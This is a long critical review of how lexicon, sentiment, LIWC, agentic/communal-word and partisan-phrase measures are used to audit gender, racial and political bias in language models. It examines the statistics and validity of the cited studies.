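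Without the refusals, HurtLex's average score was lower for North Koreans than for Americans, with a ratio of 0.79. When the researchers included the refusals, the ratio rose to 1.18. HurtLex picked up the unequal refusals only because its list contains the word "can". The program split "I can't" into "can" and "t", so it counted every refusal as hurtful. After the researchers deleted that entry, the ratio fell to 0.77. Even then, HurtLex flagged 85% to 90% of the ordinary answers because of words such as "disorder" and "political", which are hard to avoid when discussing mental illness and North Korea.

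HONEST is also still in use. The Python package described in *FairLangProc* (2025) includes it but lets users supply their own list, and the example list has only six words, including "stupid" and "idiot". Two auditors could therefore both report an HONEST score after counting different words. *Out of Sight Out of Mind, Out of Sight Out of Mind* (2025) used HONEST in Arabic, German and English, and found that scores were lower where HurtLex lacked the hurtful words that the models wrote in Arabic or German. The survey *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) also warns that the metric depends on how well the list covers a language and fits its culture.

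Auditors also still use VADER. *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) uses it to compare average sentiment towards different groups in models compressed to save memory. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) uses it to compare models' imitations of the dialect with text written by people. GPT-4o's sentences averaged 0.26, against 0.135 for the human ones. Gemma and Llama were much closer to the human average, at 0.146 and 0.160. GPT-4o's more positive sentences could be friendly or a caricature, and VADER can't distinguish the two.

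Feng, Fang and Evans (2026) used VADER more carefully in *The Illusion of Debiasing*, which tested whether telling a model to adopt a personality, such as an agreeable one, makes its text about different groups more equal. They had three models complete BOLD prompts and calculated the average absolute difference in sentiment between groups, with 95% confidence intervals. For GPT-4o-mini without an assigned personality, the difference between texts about men and women was 0.17, with an interval from 0.04 to 0.30.

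Although this interval excludes zero, it isn't good evidence of bias, because noise inflates absolute differences, as it does HELM's scores. Two groups that the model treated identically would differ by about 0.05 on average, given 50 texts per gender and the variation that the interval implies. The researchers mainly measured how much the difference changed when they added a personality, which avoids most of this problem. They found no clear change in the large majority of cases.

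They also had another language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, rate 3,891 of the texts. Its ratings correlated .45 with VADER's. The two scorers agreed 76% of the time on whether a personality made a model's text more positive or more negative, but only 54% of the time on whether it widened or narrowed the differences between groups. Most of the changes in group differences were too small to distinguish from noise, so even two good scorers would often have disagreed. Feng and colleagues sensibly treat the comparison as support for their findings about tone, but not for every finding about group differences.

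### What does a score near zero mean?

An HONEST score near zero means that a model rarely used the listed offensive words, whereas a VADER sentiment score near zero means that a text was neutral or that its positive and negative words cancelled out.

*MASCRDM* (2026) nevertheless treats sentiment scores closer to zero on BOLD as a sign of less bias. By this standard, a model that writes warmly about every group is more biased than one that writes about them all in a flat tone. A model could also get a perfect average of zero for a group by praising half its members and insulting the rest. An auditor interested in equal treatment should compare scores between groups and look at the spread within each group as well as the average.

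If none of 2,100 HONEST completions contains a listed offensive word, and the completions are independent, the auditor can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 0.14%. This limit applies only to listed words on similar prompts. The model may still insult people in other words or write nothing meaningful. In Touileb and Nozza's study, SwedishBERT2 and DanishRoBERTa both scored zero with K = 1, but they mostly produced nonsense such as punctuation marks.

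Modern chat models seldom use slurs, so these scores leave little to compare. Feng and colleagues chose VADER partly because Perspective had flagged almost nothing in their models' text. Yet the same models showed clear bias on other tests. In one, the models had to assign positive and negative words to a marginalised or a mainstream group. Their average scores were between 0.93 and 1.00, where 1 means every choice fitted the stereotype. That test forces a choice, so it may exaggerate how much stereotypes affect ordinary answers.

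Another test gave the models questions they could not answer from the information provided, with "unknown" as an option. GPT-4o-mini scored 0 for gender and race, but 70 out of 100 for physical appearance. A score of 70 means the model wrongly picked a person in at least 70% of the physical appearance questions, mostly in line with the stereotype, and it could do so without using any offensive words.

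Refusals can also make a score misleadingly low. The toxicity classifier that Kashif and colleagues tested flagged none of the 154 refusals, and Bias-Lexicon, a list of 2,122 terms, flagged only four. On the questions about feelings, the lexicon's average score was 2.16 times as high for North Koreans as for Americans without the refusals, and 1.95 times as high with them. Refusing more questions about North Koreans therefore made the models look less biased against them. Kashif and colleagues recommend reporting each group's refusal rate separately and scoring only the answers the model gave.

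## Do lists of agentic and communal words capture how people are portrayed?

Chatbots rarely insult anyone in a reference letter, so auditors look at the kind of praise they use instead of searching for offensive words. Agentic language presents a person as leading and achieving, while communal language presents them as caring and supportive. Counts of these words can show that a model writes differently about men and women. There is much less evidence that these counts reflect how readers see the person. In the bedtime stories that Muthukumarana and colleagues collected, counts of agency words correlated only .25 with people's ratings.

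### Where the lists come from

Most of the lists grew out of research on human-written letters. *Kelly is a Warm Person, Joseph is a Role Model* (Wan, Pu and colleagues, 2023) summarises this research. Letter writers tend to call women "compassionate" or "delightful" and men "exceptional" or a "leader". They also use more "standout" words, such as "superb" and "outstanding", for men. Readers generally see people described in agentic language as more hireable, so these differences could make women less likely to be hired.

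Job advertisements are the other main source of word lists. Gaucher, Friesen and Kay published lists of masculine and feminine words in 2011 and found that adverts with many masculine words appealed less to women. Wan and colleagues' masculine and feminine lists are very similar to these.

There is evidence that letters for men and women differ in wording, and that wording affects how people react. But an auditor also needs to know whether a letter with more agentic words makes the person seem more agentic to readers. Testing this would require ratings of whole letters, like the essay ratings that Pennebaker and Francis collected for LIWC.

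The lists also have gaps. The agentic list in Wan and colleagues' audit has only ten entries, including "outspoken", "daring" and the stem *ambitio-*. Their leadership list consists of the stem *execut-*, "manage", "lead" and "led". Taken literally, it misses "leader" and "leadership". Some entries also match text that doesn't describe the applicant. "Best" is a standout word, so signing a letter "Best regards" counts as standout language about the applicant. The agentic stem *confiden-* matches "I can confidently say", which describes the letter's writer.

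### Reference letters

Wan and colleagues first asked ChatGPT for 120 letters about Kelly, a woman, and Joseph, a man, varying their age and occupation. They compared the letters using odds ratios. A value above 1 means a category's words were relatively more common in the letters about Joseph.

| Category | Odds ratio |
|---|---|
| Masculine | 1.25 |
| Agentic | 1.18 |
| Ability | 1.08 |
| Leadership | 1.07 |
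| Standout | 1.06 |
| Professional | 1.00 |
| Communal | 0.91 |
| Feminine | 0.85 |
| Personal | 0.84 |

The pattern fits the stereotype, but most of the differences are small and the table has no confidence intervals. For an odds ratio of 1.18 to be statistically significant, the letters would need at least about 560 agentic words in total, or nearly five per letter. The complete letter about Joseph in the paper's appendix contains only one, "confidently", which describes the letter's writer rather than Joseph ("I can confidently say").

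In the second, much larger experiment, the researchers took biographies from Wikipedia, changed names and pronouns to get equal numbers of men and women, and asked ChatGPT and Alpaca, an open model, for a letter about each person. ChatGPT produced 6,028 letters and Alpaca produced 4,228. The researchers listed the words that most distinguished the men's letters from the women's and computed WEAT scores, an embedding measure, but they measured agency with a classifier that labels each sentence agentic or communal.

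Letters about men had a larger share of agentic sentences than letters about women, with t statistics of 10.47 for ChatGPT and 8.42 for Alpaca. A t statistic grows with the number of letters, so these high values don't necessarily mean the gaps are large. As effect sizes, both gaps are about a quarter of a standard deviation, assuming Alpaca's letters were split evenly by gender. Wan and colleagues rely on hand-picked excerpts to show what the gap looks like to a reader.

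In *What's in a Name?*, Kaplan, Palitsky and colleagues (2024) used 200 names instead of two. They collected 1,400 letters from ChatGPT-3.5, using prompts for a research position, an early career award and a "kind colleague" award, plus a longer version of each prompt. They took their agentic list ("excel", "leader") and communal list ("conscientious", "communication skills") from a systematic review of human-written letters, and added 22 of LIWC's own categories. All their outcome measures came from LIWC.

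Female names received more communal or doubt-raising language on four of the six prompts, and more references to other people on five. For agentic language, statistically significant differences favoured men on some prompts and women on others, so an auditor who had tried only one prompt could have reported either result. These counts do not measure how large the differences were.

The later systematic review *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models* (2025) reports that Kaplan and colleagues found significantly more agentic terms in letters for men, but it doesn't mention the prompts where the difference went the other way.

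Category names can mislead too. LIWC's "clout" summary score is supposed to reflect status and power, and it was higher for female names on five of the six prompts. Kaplan and colleagues had predicted this result, but they counted it as a communal stereotype rather than as evidence that ChatGPT gave women more status, because the score goes up with social words and pronouns like "we". They also planned to compare emotional tone, but dropped the comparison because nearly every letter scored 0.99 out of 1.

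Researchers still use this method on newer models. In *Does ChatGPT Show Gender Bias When Drafting Letters of Recommendation*, Mao, Glenn and colleagues (2026) gave 30 pairs of prompts to ChatGPT-5.0 and compared the resulting letters on 32 LIWC measures. The prompts in each pair differed only in the applicant's gendered name and pronouns, which rules out differences in the applicants' achievements. But with 32 tests at the usual 5% threshold, an auditor should expect one or two significant results by chance unless they correct for multiple tests, as Kaplan and colleagues did.

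### Messages aimed at men, women and age groups

*Who Gets Which Message?* (Islam, 2026) adapted Wan and colleagues' word lists to persuasive writing. GPT-4o, Llama-3.3 and Mistral-Large-2.1 wrote 50-word messages urging people of a given gender and age to support either fossil fuels or clean energy.

In the first part, each model wrote only eight messages for men and eight for women. The odds ratios for agentic words all favoured men: 4.03 for GPT-4o, 1.44 for Llama and 4.20 for Mistral. A few words can produce such ratios. Suppose the men's and women's messages each contained 20 words from all the lists combined. Under the paper's formula, which adds 1 to every count, three agentic words for men and none for women would give an odds ratio of 4.7, while two for men and none for women would give 3.3. Islam acknowledges that the sample is small and treats this part as a diagnostic baseline.

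The lists include words that the prompt makes likely, a problem that more messages would not fix. "Man" and "guy" count as masculine, "woman" and "lady" as feminine, "young" as energy, and the stems *senior-* and *old-* as frailty. If a model greets "seniors" because the prompt specifies them as the audience, the greeting adds to their frailty score.

The topic of the messages can also inflate the count. The warmth list contains the stems *support-* and *secur-*, and the prompt asks for messages in favour of "supporting" an industry. One of GPT-4o's messages to older men talks about "supporting oil and gas", says that these fuels keep heating "secure", and ends by asking readers to "support traditional energy". All three words count as warmth, but none expresses warmth towards older men. Islam found much higher odds ratios for warmth words in messages to older people (6.27 for GPT-4o and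 6.31 for Llama) and interpreted this as a stereotype. That may be right, but checking it would require reading the matches.

In the second part, each model wrote 440 messages, now with a theme and an American region in the prompt. Islam scored agency by comparing the number of high-agency verbs (H) with the number of low-agency verbs (L):

agency = (H − L) / (H + L)

The agency score runs from −1 to 1 and is undefined for messages with no listed verb. Many messages contained none, so only 298 of GPT-4o's messages, 241 of Mistral's and 70 of Llama's had a score. GPT-4o's score was higher for men (0.60 against 0.42, p = .044), while the other two models showed no significant difference.

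The finding on certainty was more consistent. All three models used more words like "will" and fewer like "might" when writing to men, by roughly 0.3 standard deviations. But the list of hedges includes "can". One of Mistral's messages to women, which includes "let's lead the charge!" and "Together, we can power progress", got the lowest possible score for both agency and certainty. Another message got the highest possible agency score, apparently because the program misclassified the noun "storms" as a verb.

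Islam then summed agency, certainty and a weighted count of commands into a "persuasion bias index" and found that it hardly correlated with VADER sentiment scores (−.05 to .11). This is evidence of discriminant validity, since it shows that the index doesn't just measure sentiment. Showing that it measures persuasive force would require data on people's reactions to the messages.

### Does a trained classifier do better?

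Wan and Chang (2024), in *White Men Lead, Black Women Help?*, argue that auditors should use a classifier instead of matching words. Their benchmark, LABE, has 5,400 prompts for biographies, professor reviews and reference letters about people of two genders and four racial groups. A classifier labels each sentence in the replies as agentic or communal.

Matching words against a list can miss how a letter portrays someone. In one letter from the 2023 audit, ChatGPT describes a man as "unafraid to speak his mind", which is clearly agentic but contains none of the ten entries on that audit's agentic list. The corresponding letter for a woman says that she "is able to collaborate well with others". None of those words is on the communal list, but "able" is on the ability list. A count would therefore miss the contrast between the two descriptions and add to the woman's ability score.

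To compare the methods, Wan and Chang built a dataset of 3,724 sentences. They asked GPT-3.5 to rewrite each sentence from a set of biographies twice, once to sound agentic and once to sound communal. Two people then relabelled the results, and the researchers removed ambiguous cases. They trained classifiers on 80% of the sentences and kept 373 for testing, 199 agentic and 174 communal. The table also includes two trivial rules for comparison.

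| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Word matching | 46.65% |
| Calling every sentence communal | 46.65% |
| Sentiment classifier | 52.28% |
| Calling every sentence agentic | 53.35% |
| Agency classifier from the 2023 audit | 66.49% |
| BERT, trained on the new dataset | 91.69% |

Word matching scored 46.65%, exactly what a program would get by answering "communal" every time. The paper's three kinds of F1 score also match what that program would get. So word matching seems to have labelled all 373 sentences communal, either because the lists matched almost nothing and ties went to "communal", or because of a fault in the code. In the first case, the same lists would have scored 53.35% and beaten the sentiment method if ties had gone to "agentic". The 46.65% is therefore very weak evidence of how well listed words separate agentic sentences from communal ones.

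The 91.69% score is also hard to interpret. The best classifier was trained on GPT-3.5's paraphrases and tested on others from the same prompt, so it may have learned how GPT-3.5 writes when asked to sound "achievement-oriented". Llama 2 scored 54% when given definitions and an example, but 88% after training on the dataset, which suggests that much of the advantage comes from familiarity with this kind of sentence.

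The best evidence for this worry is the 2023 classifier. It scored about 90% on its own test set but 66.49% on the new one, although both consisted of ChatGPT's paraphrases of biographies. If accuracy can fall that far between such similar datasets, it could also fall on real letters. The test also left out neutral sentences, such as "I am writing to recommend...", which are common in real letters and which the classifier has to label as either agentic or communal.

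I would still expect a good classifier to beat a ten-entry list, because it can use the whole sentence.

A proper test of whether lists of agentic and communal words capture how people are portrayed would need letters written by people, labels from readers, neutral sentences, and separate error rates for letters about men and letters about women.

Wan and Chang used the classifier to compare ChatGPT, Mistral and Llama 3 with human writing. Their main measure is the percentage of agentic sentences minus the percentage of communal ones. Every sentence is classified as one or the other, so this measure doubles any difference between groups in the share of agentic sentences. In human-written biographies, 68.9% of the sentences about men were agentic, against 63.8% for women, a difference of about five points that the paper reports as 10.12.

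They conclude that the models are more gender-biased than people, but the evidence is uneven. For biographies, only Mistral had a larger difference (10.87) than the human texts, while ChatGPT (8.49) and Llama 3 (8.51) had smaller ones. For reference letters, the researchers found no public collection of human-written letters, so they used model-written letters from the 2023 audit instead. Professor reviews were the only category in which every model had a larger difference than the human texts, at 6.57 to 11.51 compared with 1.86 for students' reviews.

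The benchmark's overall bias score is the variance between groups, so, like HELM's bias scores, it doesn't show which group is favoured. It therefore hides a reversal in ChatGPT's reviews of White professors, which favoured men by 5.56 before the researchers told it to avoid bias and women by 16.84 afterwards.

### Stereotypes in flattering words

Lists and classifiers both require someone to decide in advance what to look for. In *Marked Personas*, Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky (2023) instead took the words from the texts themselves. They prompted GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with instructions such as "Imagine you are an Asian woman. Describe yourself", and collected 2,700 self-descriptions covering five racial or ethnic groups and three genders.

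The first test used a preset list of stereotypes about Black people. The models never used the list's hostile words, such as "criminal" and "lazy", but they did use "tall" and "athletic". GPT-3.5 also used those two words for White people, so its White personas scored higher on Black stereotypes than its Black personas.

Their alternative works in three steps:

1. Choose a group, such as Asian women, and the default groups to compare it with, here White people and men.
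2. For each word, calculate how much more often it appears in the group's texts than in each default group's texts, allowing for the fact that rare words vary more by chance.
3. Keep the words that are significantly more common in both comparisons.

The distinguishing words for Asian women included "petite", "delicate" and "silky". Those for Black women included "strength" and "resilience", and those for Latina women included "vibrant" and "curvaceous". None of the listed words is negative according to VADER. The full texts had average VADER scores of 0.83 for GPT-4 and 0.93 for GPT-3.5, close to the maximum of 1, so a sentiment audit would have found very little wrong.

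An agentic word count could even make some of these patterns look favourable. In GPT-3.5's texts, "independent" stood out only for women, especially Middle Eastern women, and "leader" and "powerful" only for Black people. Cheng and colleagues suspect that these words come from attempts to reduce bias. They argue that praising people as independent only when they belong to a group seen as dependent draws attention to that stereotype.

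The method finds differences, and the researchers then have to decide which ones matter. "Beard" distinguishes men, but few people would call that harmful. They object to "resilience" because earlier research links the image of the strong Black woman to psychological distress, but they did not ask readers how the texts came across. With their threshold, a word equally common for two groups would pass a single comparison about one time in 40, so a long vocabulary will produce some false discoveries. The method works well for finding candidate words, which an auditor can then check with readers and count in new texts.

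### Care records

Unlike reference letters, which are supposed to flatter, care records are supposed to describe what is wrong. *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) used Llama 3 to create gender-swapped versions of 617 real records about older people in London. Four models then summarised both versions of each record at six lengths. Because the paired records contained the same facts, a consistent difference between the summaries had to come from how the model responded to gender.

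Llama 3 showed no significant differences on any measure. Google's Gemma showed many.

| Gemma's summaries | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Physical health words | 14,391 | 15,065 |
| Mental health words | 3,351 | 3,623 |
| "unable" | 276 | 373 |
| "complex" | 105 | 167 |
| "disabled" | 1 | 18 |
| "despite" | 753 | 478 |
| "text" | 5,042 | 2,726 |

Summaries of men's records contain about 5% more physical health words, or one extra word in every five or six summaries. The individual words are more informative than this total. "Text" is so common for women because Gemma often began their summaries with a phrase like "The text describes", while it began men's summaries with their needs. In one pair of summaries, the man had "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19", and the woman had "subsequent health complications".

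Rickman also used two sentiment measures, the regard classifier and a general sentiment classifier called SiEBERT. Both scored Gemma's summaries of women as slightly more positive than those of men, by 0.007 and 0.042 on scales from 0 to 1. The word counts suggest that this is because the women's summaries leave out more health problems. Councils allocate care according to need, so a more positive summary could mean less help. An auditor with only the sentiment scores might instead conclude that Gemma favours women.

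The two classifiers correlated only .09, so their agreement on Gemma is weaker support than it seems. Rickman had dropped a third classifier because its scores for the original records changed when only the gender was swapped. The agency classifiers need to be tested with the same gender swap.

The evidence that Gemma treats the two versions differently is strong. Rickman also searched for 54 medical terms and found only 18 cases where a summary mentioned one that was missing from the record, so the models were mostly leaving out women's conditions rather than inventing men's. The claim that Gemma downplays women's needs is plausible but depends more on selected examples, and not all of them support it. In one pair, the man is described as "a disabled individual" and the woman as "a wheelchair user", which is arguably the more informative description.

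Nobody tested whether these differences change the care people get. Rickman says they may, but notes that an in-person assessment should correct some first impressions. An experiment could test this by giving social workers one summary from each pair and comparing how much care they recommend.

The commentary *Sex and gender in digital mental health* claims more than the data show. Gemma used more mental health words for men, but the commentary says that Gemma turned women's physical problems into "emotional sensitivity and anxiety". It calls this diagnostic overshadowing, where clinicians mistake physical complaints for emotional ones. "Emotional" was significantly more common for women only in the summaries from BART, an older model, which used it 33 times for women and 6 times for men. But BART used "anxious" 30 times for men and once for women.

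## What do tone and political-slant scores mean when a model wrote the text?

Researchers use agentic and communal word counts to describe the person a text is about. They also count words to describe how cheerful, confident, sincere or partisan the text itself sounds. The research behind these scores studied people, not language models.

### LIWC's summary scores

Most LIWC scores are plain percentages, but four "summary" scores each combine several kinds of words. LIWC's guide describes them as follows.

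| Score | What a high score is meant to reflect | Where the score came from |
|---|---|---|
| Analytic | Formal, logical thinking | Statistical patterns in small grammatical words, such as articles and pronouns |
| Clout | Status, confidence or leadership | Studies of people interacting with one another |
| Authentic | Speaking without filtering oneself | Experiments that led people to be honest or deceptive, and later research on deception |
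| Tone | Positive rather than negative emotion | Positive and negative word counts, combined |

LIWC uses the normal curve to convert each combination into a percentile from 1 to 99. An average text scores 50, a text one standard deviation above average scores 84, and a text two standard deviations above scores 98. An Authentic score of 90 therefore means that the text's wording is more typical of "authentic" language than the wording of about 90% of the texts in the comparison group, not that 90% of its words are authentic.

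The guide doesn't name the comparison texts, and the exact formulas are proprietary. The research it recommends for understanding the scores covers human language, including college admissions essays and Bruce Springsteen's speech. So a chatbot's score shows where its wording would fall among texts by people.

Percentiles also make gaps between groups harder to interpret. A ten-point gap is about a quarter of a standard deviation between 50 and 60 but more than one between 89 and 99, so an auditor has to check where on the scale it lies. Near the top, scores may not show a gap at all, as with the recommendation letters in Kaplan and colleagues' study, nearly all of which got the maximum for tone.

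### More authentic than Whitman

The Authentic score began as a way to tell honest people from liars. LIWC's developers now think it reflects self-monitoring, or how carefully people control what they say, more than deception. Prepared speeches tend to score low and spontaneous conversations between close friends high.

*Decoding AI Authorship* (Alsadhan, 2026) compared 300 poems each by Walt Whitman and William Wordsworth, and 3,000 tweets each by Donald Trump and Barack Obama, with imitations by three models. The prompts were short, such as a request for a poem "exclusively in the style of" Whitman on a given topic. The table shows the median Authentic scores.

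| Author | Original | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whitman | 60 | 88 | 84 | 93 |
| Wordsworth | 26 | 81 | 78 | 91 |
| Trump | 18 | 27 | 10 | 16 |
| Obama | 19 | 8 | 3 | 7 |

The score more plausibly reflects the kind of text than the writer's sincerity. If it measured sincerity, all three models would be more sincere when imitating Whitman than Whitman was as himself, and Claude would be very sincere as a poet and very guarded as Obama. Whitman's and Wordsworth's scores differ by 35 points, but the scores of Claude's imitations differ by only about one, so Claude seems to have written much the same sort of poem for both.

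It isn't clear which words produced the high scores. One candidate is "I", which truthful people used more than liars in the original experiments, but Alsadhan doesn't report pronoun counts.

The median Tone score for both Trump's and Obama's original tweets is exactly 20.23, which is probably the score LIWC gives to any text with no positive or negative words. The tweets averaged 15 to 18 words, so many would contain none. The median may therefore just mean that the typical tweet was neutral, even though LIWC classifies scores below 50 as more negative in tone.

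A single positive word makes up 6% of a 16-word tweet, so it can raise the tone score a lot. GPT-4o's imitations of Obama had a median tone score of 97. Alsadhan interprets such high scores as a general positivity bias, probably caused by training on human feedback. The imitations scored higher than the originals in nine of the twelve comparisons. But Gemini's imitations of Trump had a median of 3, and its imitations of Whitman also scored lower than the originals. The models' tweets were all about economics or healthcare, while the human tweets seem to have covered more subjects, so topic could also explain part of the difference.

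### Claims about a text and claims about its author

As with emotion words, whether a reply sounds sincere and whether the model that wrote it is sincere are separate questions that need separate evidence.

To support the first claim, researchers can check whether readers find replies with higher Authentic scores more sincere. They should compare only model-written replies, because a score could separate human writing from model writing very well without tracking any difference that readers notice between two model-written replies.

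For the second claim, researchers could define a model's sincerity as giving the answer that it otherwise treats as correct. They could choose questions that a model reliably answers correctly and tell it to mislead the user on half of them while keeping the same length and style. If the Authentic score fell for the misleading answers across many subjects, that would be some evidence that the score measures honesty. The score should also stay about the same when the model rewrites an honest answer more formally. This requirement looks hard to meet, because in Alsadhan's results Claude's median scores were above 90 for both sets of poems but 16 for its Trump tweets and 7 for its Obama tweets.

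College admissions essays show why evidence from human authors doesn't settle what these scores mean when a model wrote the text. Alvero, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Tradeoffs, Applied NLP, and the State-of-the-Art Fallacy*, reused essays by 59,723 applicants to the University of California. In earlier work on the same essays, LIWC scores and essay topics together explained about 53% of the variation in applicants' scores on the SAT, an American admissions test, while topics alone explained 49%. So word counts in these essays carry information about the people who wrote them.

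The researchers then trained classifiers to guess an applicant's background from LIWC scores and ran those classifiers on essays that four models had written in response to the same questions.

| | Applicants' actual backgrounds | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | Claude 3 Haiku | Mistral Small |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent with a college degree | 51% | 90% | 77% | 88% | 74% |
| Private school | 14% | 95% | 90% | 61% | 84% |
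| Below-median grades | 50% | 86% | 50% | 93% | 61% |

Alvero and colleagues conclude that the models write more like applicants from private schools and college-educated families. This claim is about the text, since a language model has no family or schooling. The finding still matters to researchers who want to substitute model-written essays for real ones, because the model-written essays would represent some applicants much better than others.

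The size of the difference is uncertain, though. The human column shows applicants' real backgrounds, while the other columns show predictions from classifiers that the researchers describe as not extremely accurate. A fairer comparison would use predictions for both. Suppose the school classifier labelled 40% of public-school applicants and 60% of private-school applicants as private. It would then label 43% of the human essays as private, and Claude's 61% would stand out much less. The classifiers also assigned every essay to one of two human groups, even if it resembled neither.

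### How partisan phrases become a slant score

Measures of political slant also began with human authors. In 2010, the economists Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro compared the wording of American newspapers with that of members of Congress. Republicans tended to say "death tax" where Democrats said "estate tax", and newspapers differed in similar ways.

Rozado (2025), in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, a report for the Manhattan Institute, an American think tank, applied this method to language models. It has four steps:

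1. Collect what members of Congress said from 2010 to 2022, and remove common words such as "and" and procedural ones such as "chairman".
2. Count every two-word phrase for each party and score how unevenly the parties use it.
3. Remove phrases that are rare in the *New York Times*, as well as the 100 most common ones there, such as "New York".
4. Keep the 1,000 most partisan phrases for each party.

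The score in the second step is a chi-squared statistic:

score = (R × D′ − D × R′)² / [(R + D)(R + R′)(D + D′)(R′ + D′)]

*R* and *D* are the numbers of times that Republicans and Democrats use the phrase, and *R*′ and *D*′ are their uses of all other phrases. If both parties speak equally often, the score is almost proportional to a simpler expression:

(R − D)² / (R + D)

Suppose Republicans use one phrase 90 times and Democrats use it 10 times. The simpler expression gives 6,400 / 100 = 64. Another phrase, with 5,500 Republican uses and 4,500 Democratic ones, scores 1,000,000 / 10,000 = 100, so it ranks higher even though Republicans account for only 55% of its uses. This may be why Rozado's Republican phrases include "fiscal year" and "marine corps" alongside "illegal immigrants" and "job creators". The statistic identifies phrases that the parties use at different rates, whether or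 not those phrases express a political view.

To score a model, Rozado compared its use of the 2,000 phrases with each party's use of them, by means of the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD). This is zero if two sources use the phrases in the same proportions, and it grows as the proportions differ:

JSD(P, Q) = H((P + Q) / 2) − ½H(P) − ½H(Q)

Here *P* and *Q* are the two sets of proportions, and *H* is entropy, a measure of how evenly uses are spread over the phrases. The slant score is

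slant = JSD(model, Democrats) − JSD(model, Republicans)

A negative score means the model's wording is closer to Democrats' wording. For example, suppose the list had only two phrases. Democrats say "estate tax" 80% of the time and "death tax" 20% of the time, while Republicans do the reverse. A model that says "estate tax" 70% of the time has a divergence of 0.01 from Democrats and 0.19 from Republicans, so its slant is −0.18. The score depends only on these proportions, so a model that uses one of the phrases on every page can get the same score as a model that uses one once every hundred pages.

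All 20 chat models in the study scored closer to Democrats. Rozado got similar results with two other ways of comparing the frequencies, so the finding doesn't seem to depend on this particular formula.

### Using a party's words without taking its side

A phrase count can't tell which side a writer takes.

| Sentence | Whose phrase | Whose usual position |
|---|---|---|
| "Congress should keep the estate tax." | Democrats | Democrats |
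| "Congress should repeal the estate tax." | Democrats | Republicans |
| "Congress should repeal the death tax." | Republicans | Republicans |
| "The death tax affects few families, and Congress should keep it." | Republicans | Democrats |

Vocabulary can still matter, because a reply that uses the phrase "illegal immigrants" frames the subject differently from one that avoids it, even if both contain the same policy recommendation. But an auditor should report such a difference as one of vocabulary.

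Rozado's best evidence for the method comes from news articles. He scored a million of them from 48 outlets, grouped by outlet and year, and compared the scores with ratings from AllSides, which classifies outlets from left to right. The correlation was .80, much higher than most word counts in this field achieve.

This supports using the phrases to place American news outlets on a political scale. It is weaker support for scoring chatbots, partly because news outlets choose what to cover, while chatbots mostly write about what users ask. A left-leaning outlet may publish more about gun violence and a right-leaning one more about the southern border, so topics alone could produce much of the correlation. The outlets also span the political spectrum, whereas the 20 chat models all fell on the same side. A score can separate outlets that are far apart and still rank models that are close together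 poorly.

The prompts can also contribute to the score. Rozado asked the models for policy recommendations on 27 topics, including voting rights, and "voting rights" is one of the Democratic phrases. A model that recommends strict voter identification, as many Republicans do, would probably use the phrase several times just to answer the question. This is a bigger problem for the claim that all the models lean left than for comparisons between them, because every model got prompts on the same topics.

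Another test used two models that Rozado had trained to express opposing political views. LeftwingGPT used far more Democratic phrases than Republican ones, but RightwingGPT favored Republican phrases only slightly. Rozado suggests that LeftwingGPT may be more extreme, or that phrases such as "health insurance" may be more common in everyday English than phrases such as "balanced budget". If the second explanation is right, ordinary text with no political slant would score as Democratic rather than zero. The study can't rule this out because it has no sample of text known to be neutral.

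A better test would be to have one model argue for and against the same policies. If the slant score reversed when the argument did, it would be measuring position to some extent, but if it hardly moved, it would be measuring vocabulary and topic.

### Sentiment towards politicians

Besides analyzing phrases, Rozado had another language model, GPT-4o-mini, label each policy recommendation as left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning. This measures position more directly, and all the chat models again came out mostly left-leaning.

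GPT-4o-mini also rated the sentiment of texts about 290 public figures, including presidents, senators, Supreme Court justices, journalists and Western leaders. Each model wrote 15 texts about each figure, or 4,350 per model. A text scored −1 if negative towards the figure, 0 if neutral and 1 if positive. The chat models' texts were generally more positive about figures on the left.

These sentiment scores avoid one fault of VADER, which adds up every emotional word, because GPT-4o-mini was asked to judge the attitude towards a named person. But a difference in sentiment isn't necessarily favouritism. One prompt asked for the most important facts about a figure. If more of the right-leaning figures on the list had been convicted of crimes or lost office in a scandal, accurate answers would be more negative about them. To distinguish favouritism from accurate reporting, an auditor could compare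 figures with similar records, or check whether the models leave out equally important facts about one side.

The labels may also be politically biased. Rozado reports no comparison of them with human labels, and Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, found that models often classified neutral news articles as left-leaning. The models also recognised only 19.2% of far-left content and 2.0% of far-right content as such. Those models judged news rather than policy recommendations, so the finding doesn't show that GPT-4o-mini made the same mistake. Still, a model's "left-leaning" label needs checking before anyone uses it to confirm a phrase count.

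Finally, Rozado gave the models three political questionnaires, ten times each. These come closest to asking about the "preferences" in his title, though a model's answer to a forced choice may not match what it writes for users. Base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions, scored near the centre on the questionnaires but slightly left on the other three measures. Rozado thinks the questionnaires may have missed a slant because the base models' answers were often incoherent.

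He converted each of the four measures to standard deviations from the average model, then averaged them. This ranks the models but removes the neutral point. If every model moved the same distance to the right, the combined scores would not change. The ranking can therefore show which models lean further left than others, but the claim that they lean left at all has to come from the separate measures.

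### Asking readers

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall measured slant by asking people. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *New data on the political slant of AI models* (2025), 10,007 Americans compared pairs of answers from 24 models on 30 political topics, giving 180,126 assessments. Respondents perceived nearly all the models as leaning left. Many Democrats agreed, so the result is harder to dismiss as Republican suspicion of AI companies. Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that on 18 of the 30 questions, people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning.

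This is good evidence of how American readers perceive the answers. It is less direct evidence of unfairness because, as the researchers caution, people can perceive accurate information as slanted. Still, it supports the general direction of Rozado's findings with a very different method.

The two studies rank companies differently. In Rozado's combined ranking, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash were the most biased of the 20 chat models. The Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) says that people perceived Google's Gemini models as the most neutral and OpenAI's as the most slanted. The studies used different questions and may have tested different versions of Gemini, and phrases made up only a quarter of Rozado's score. The disagreement therefore can't show that phrase counts are wrong, but it is a good reason not to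 rank companies based on one study.

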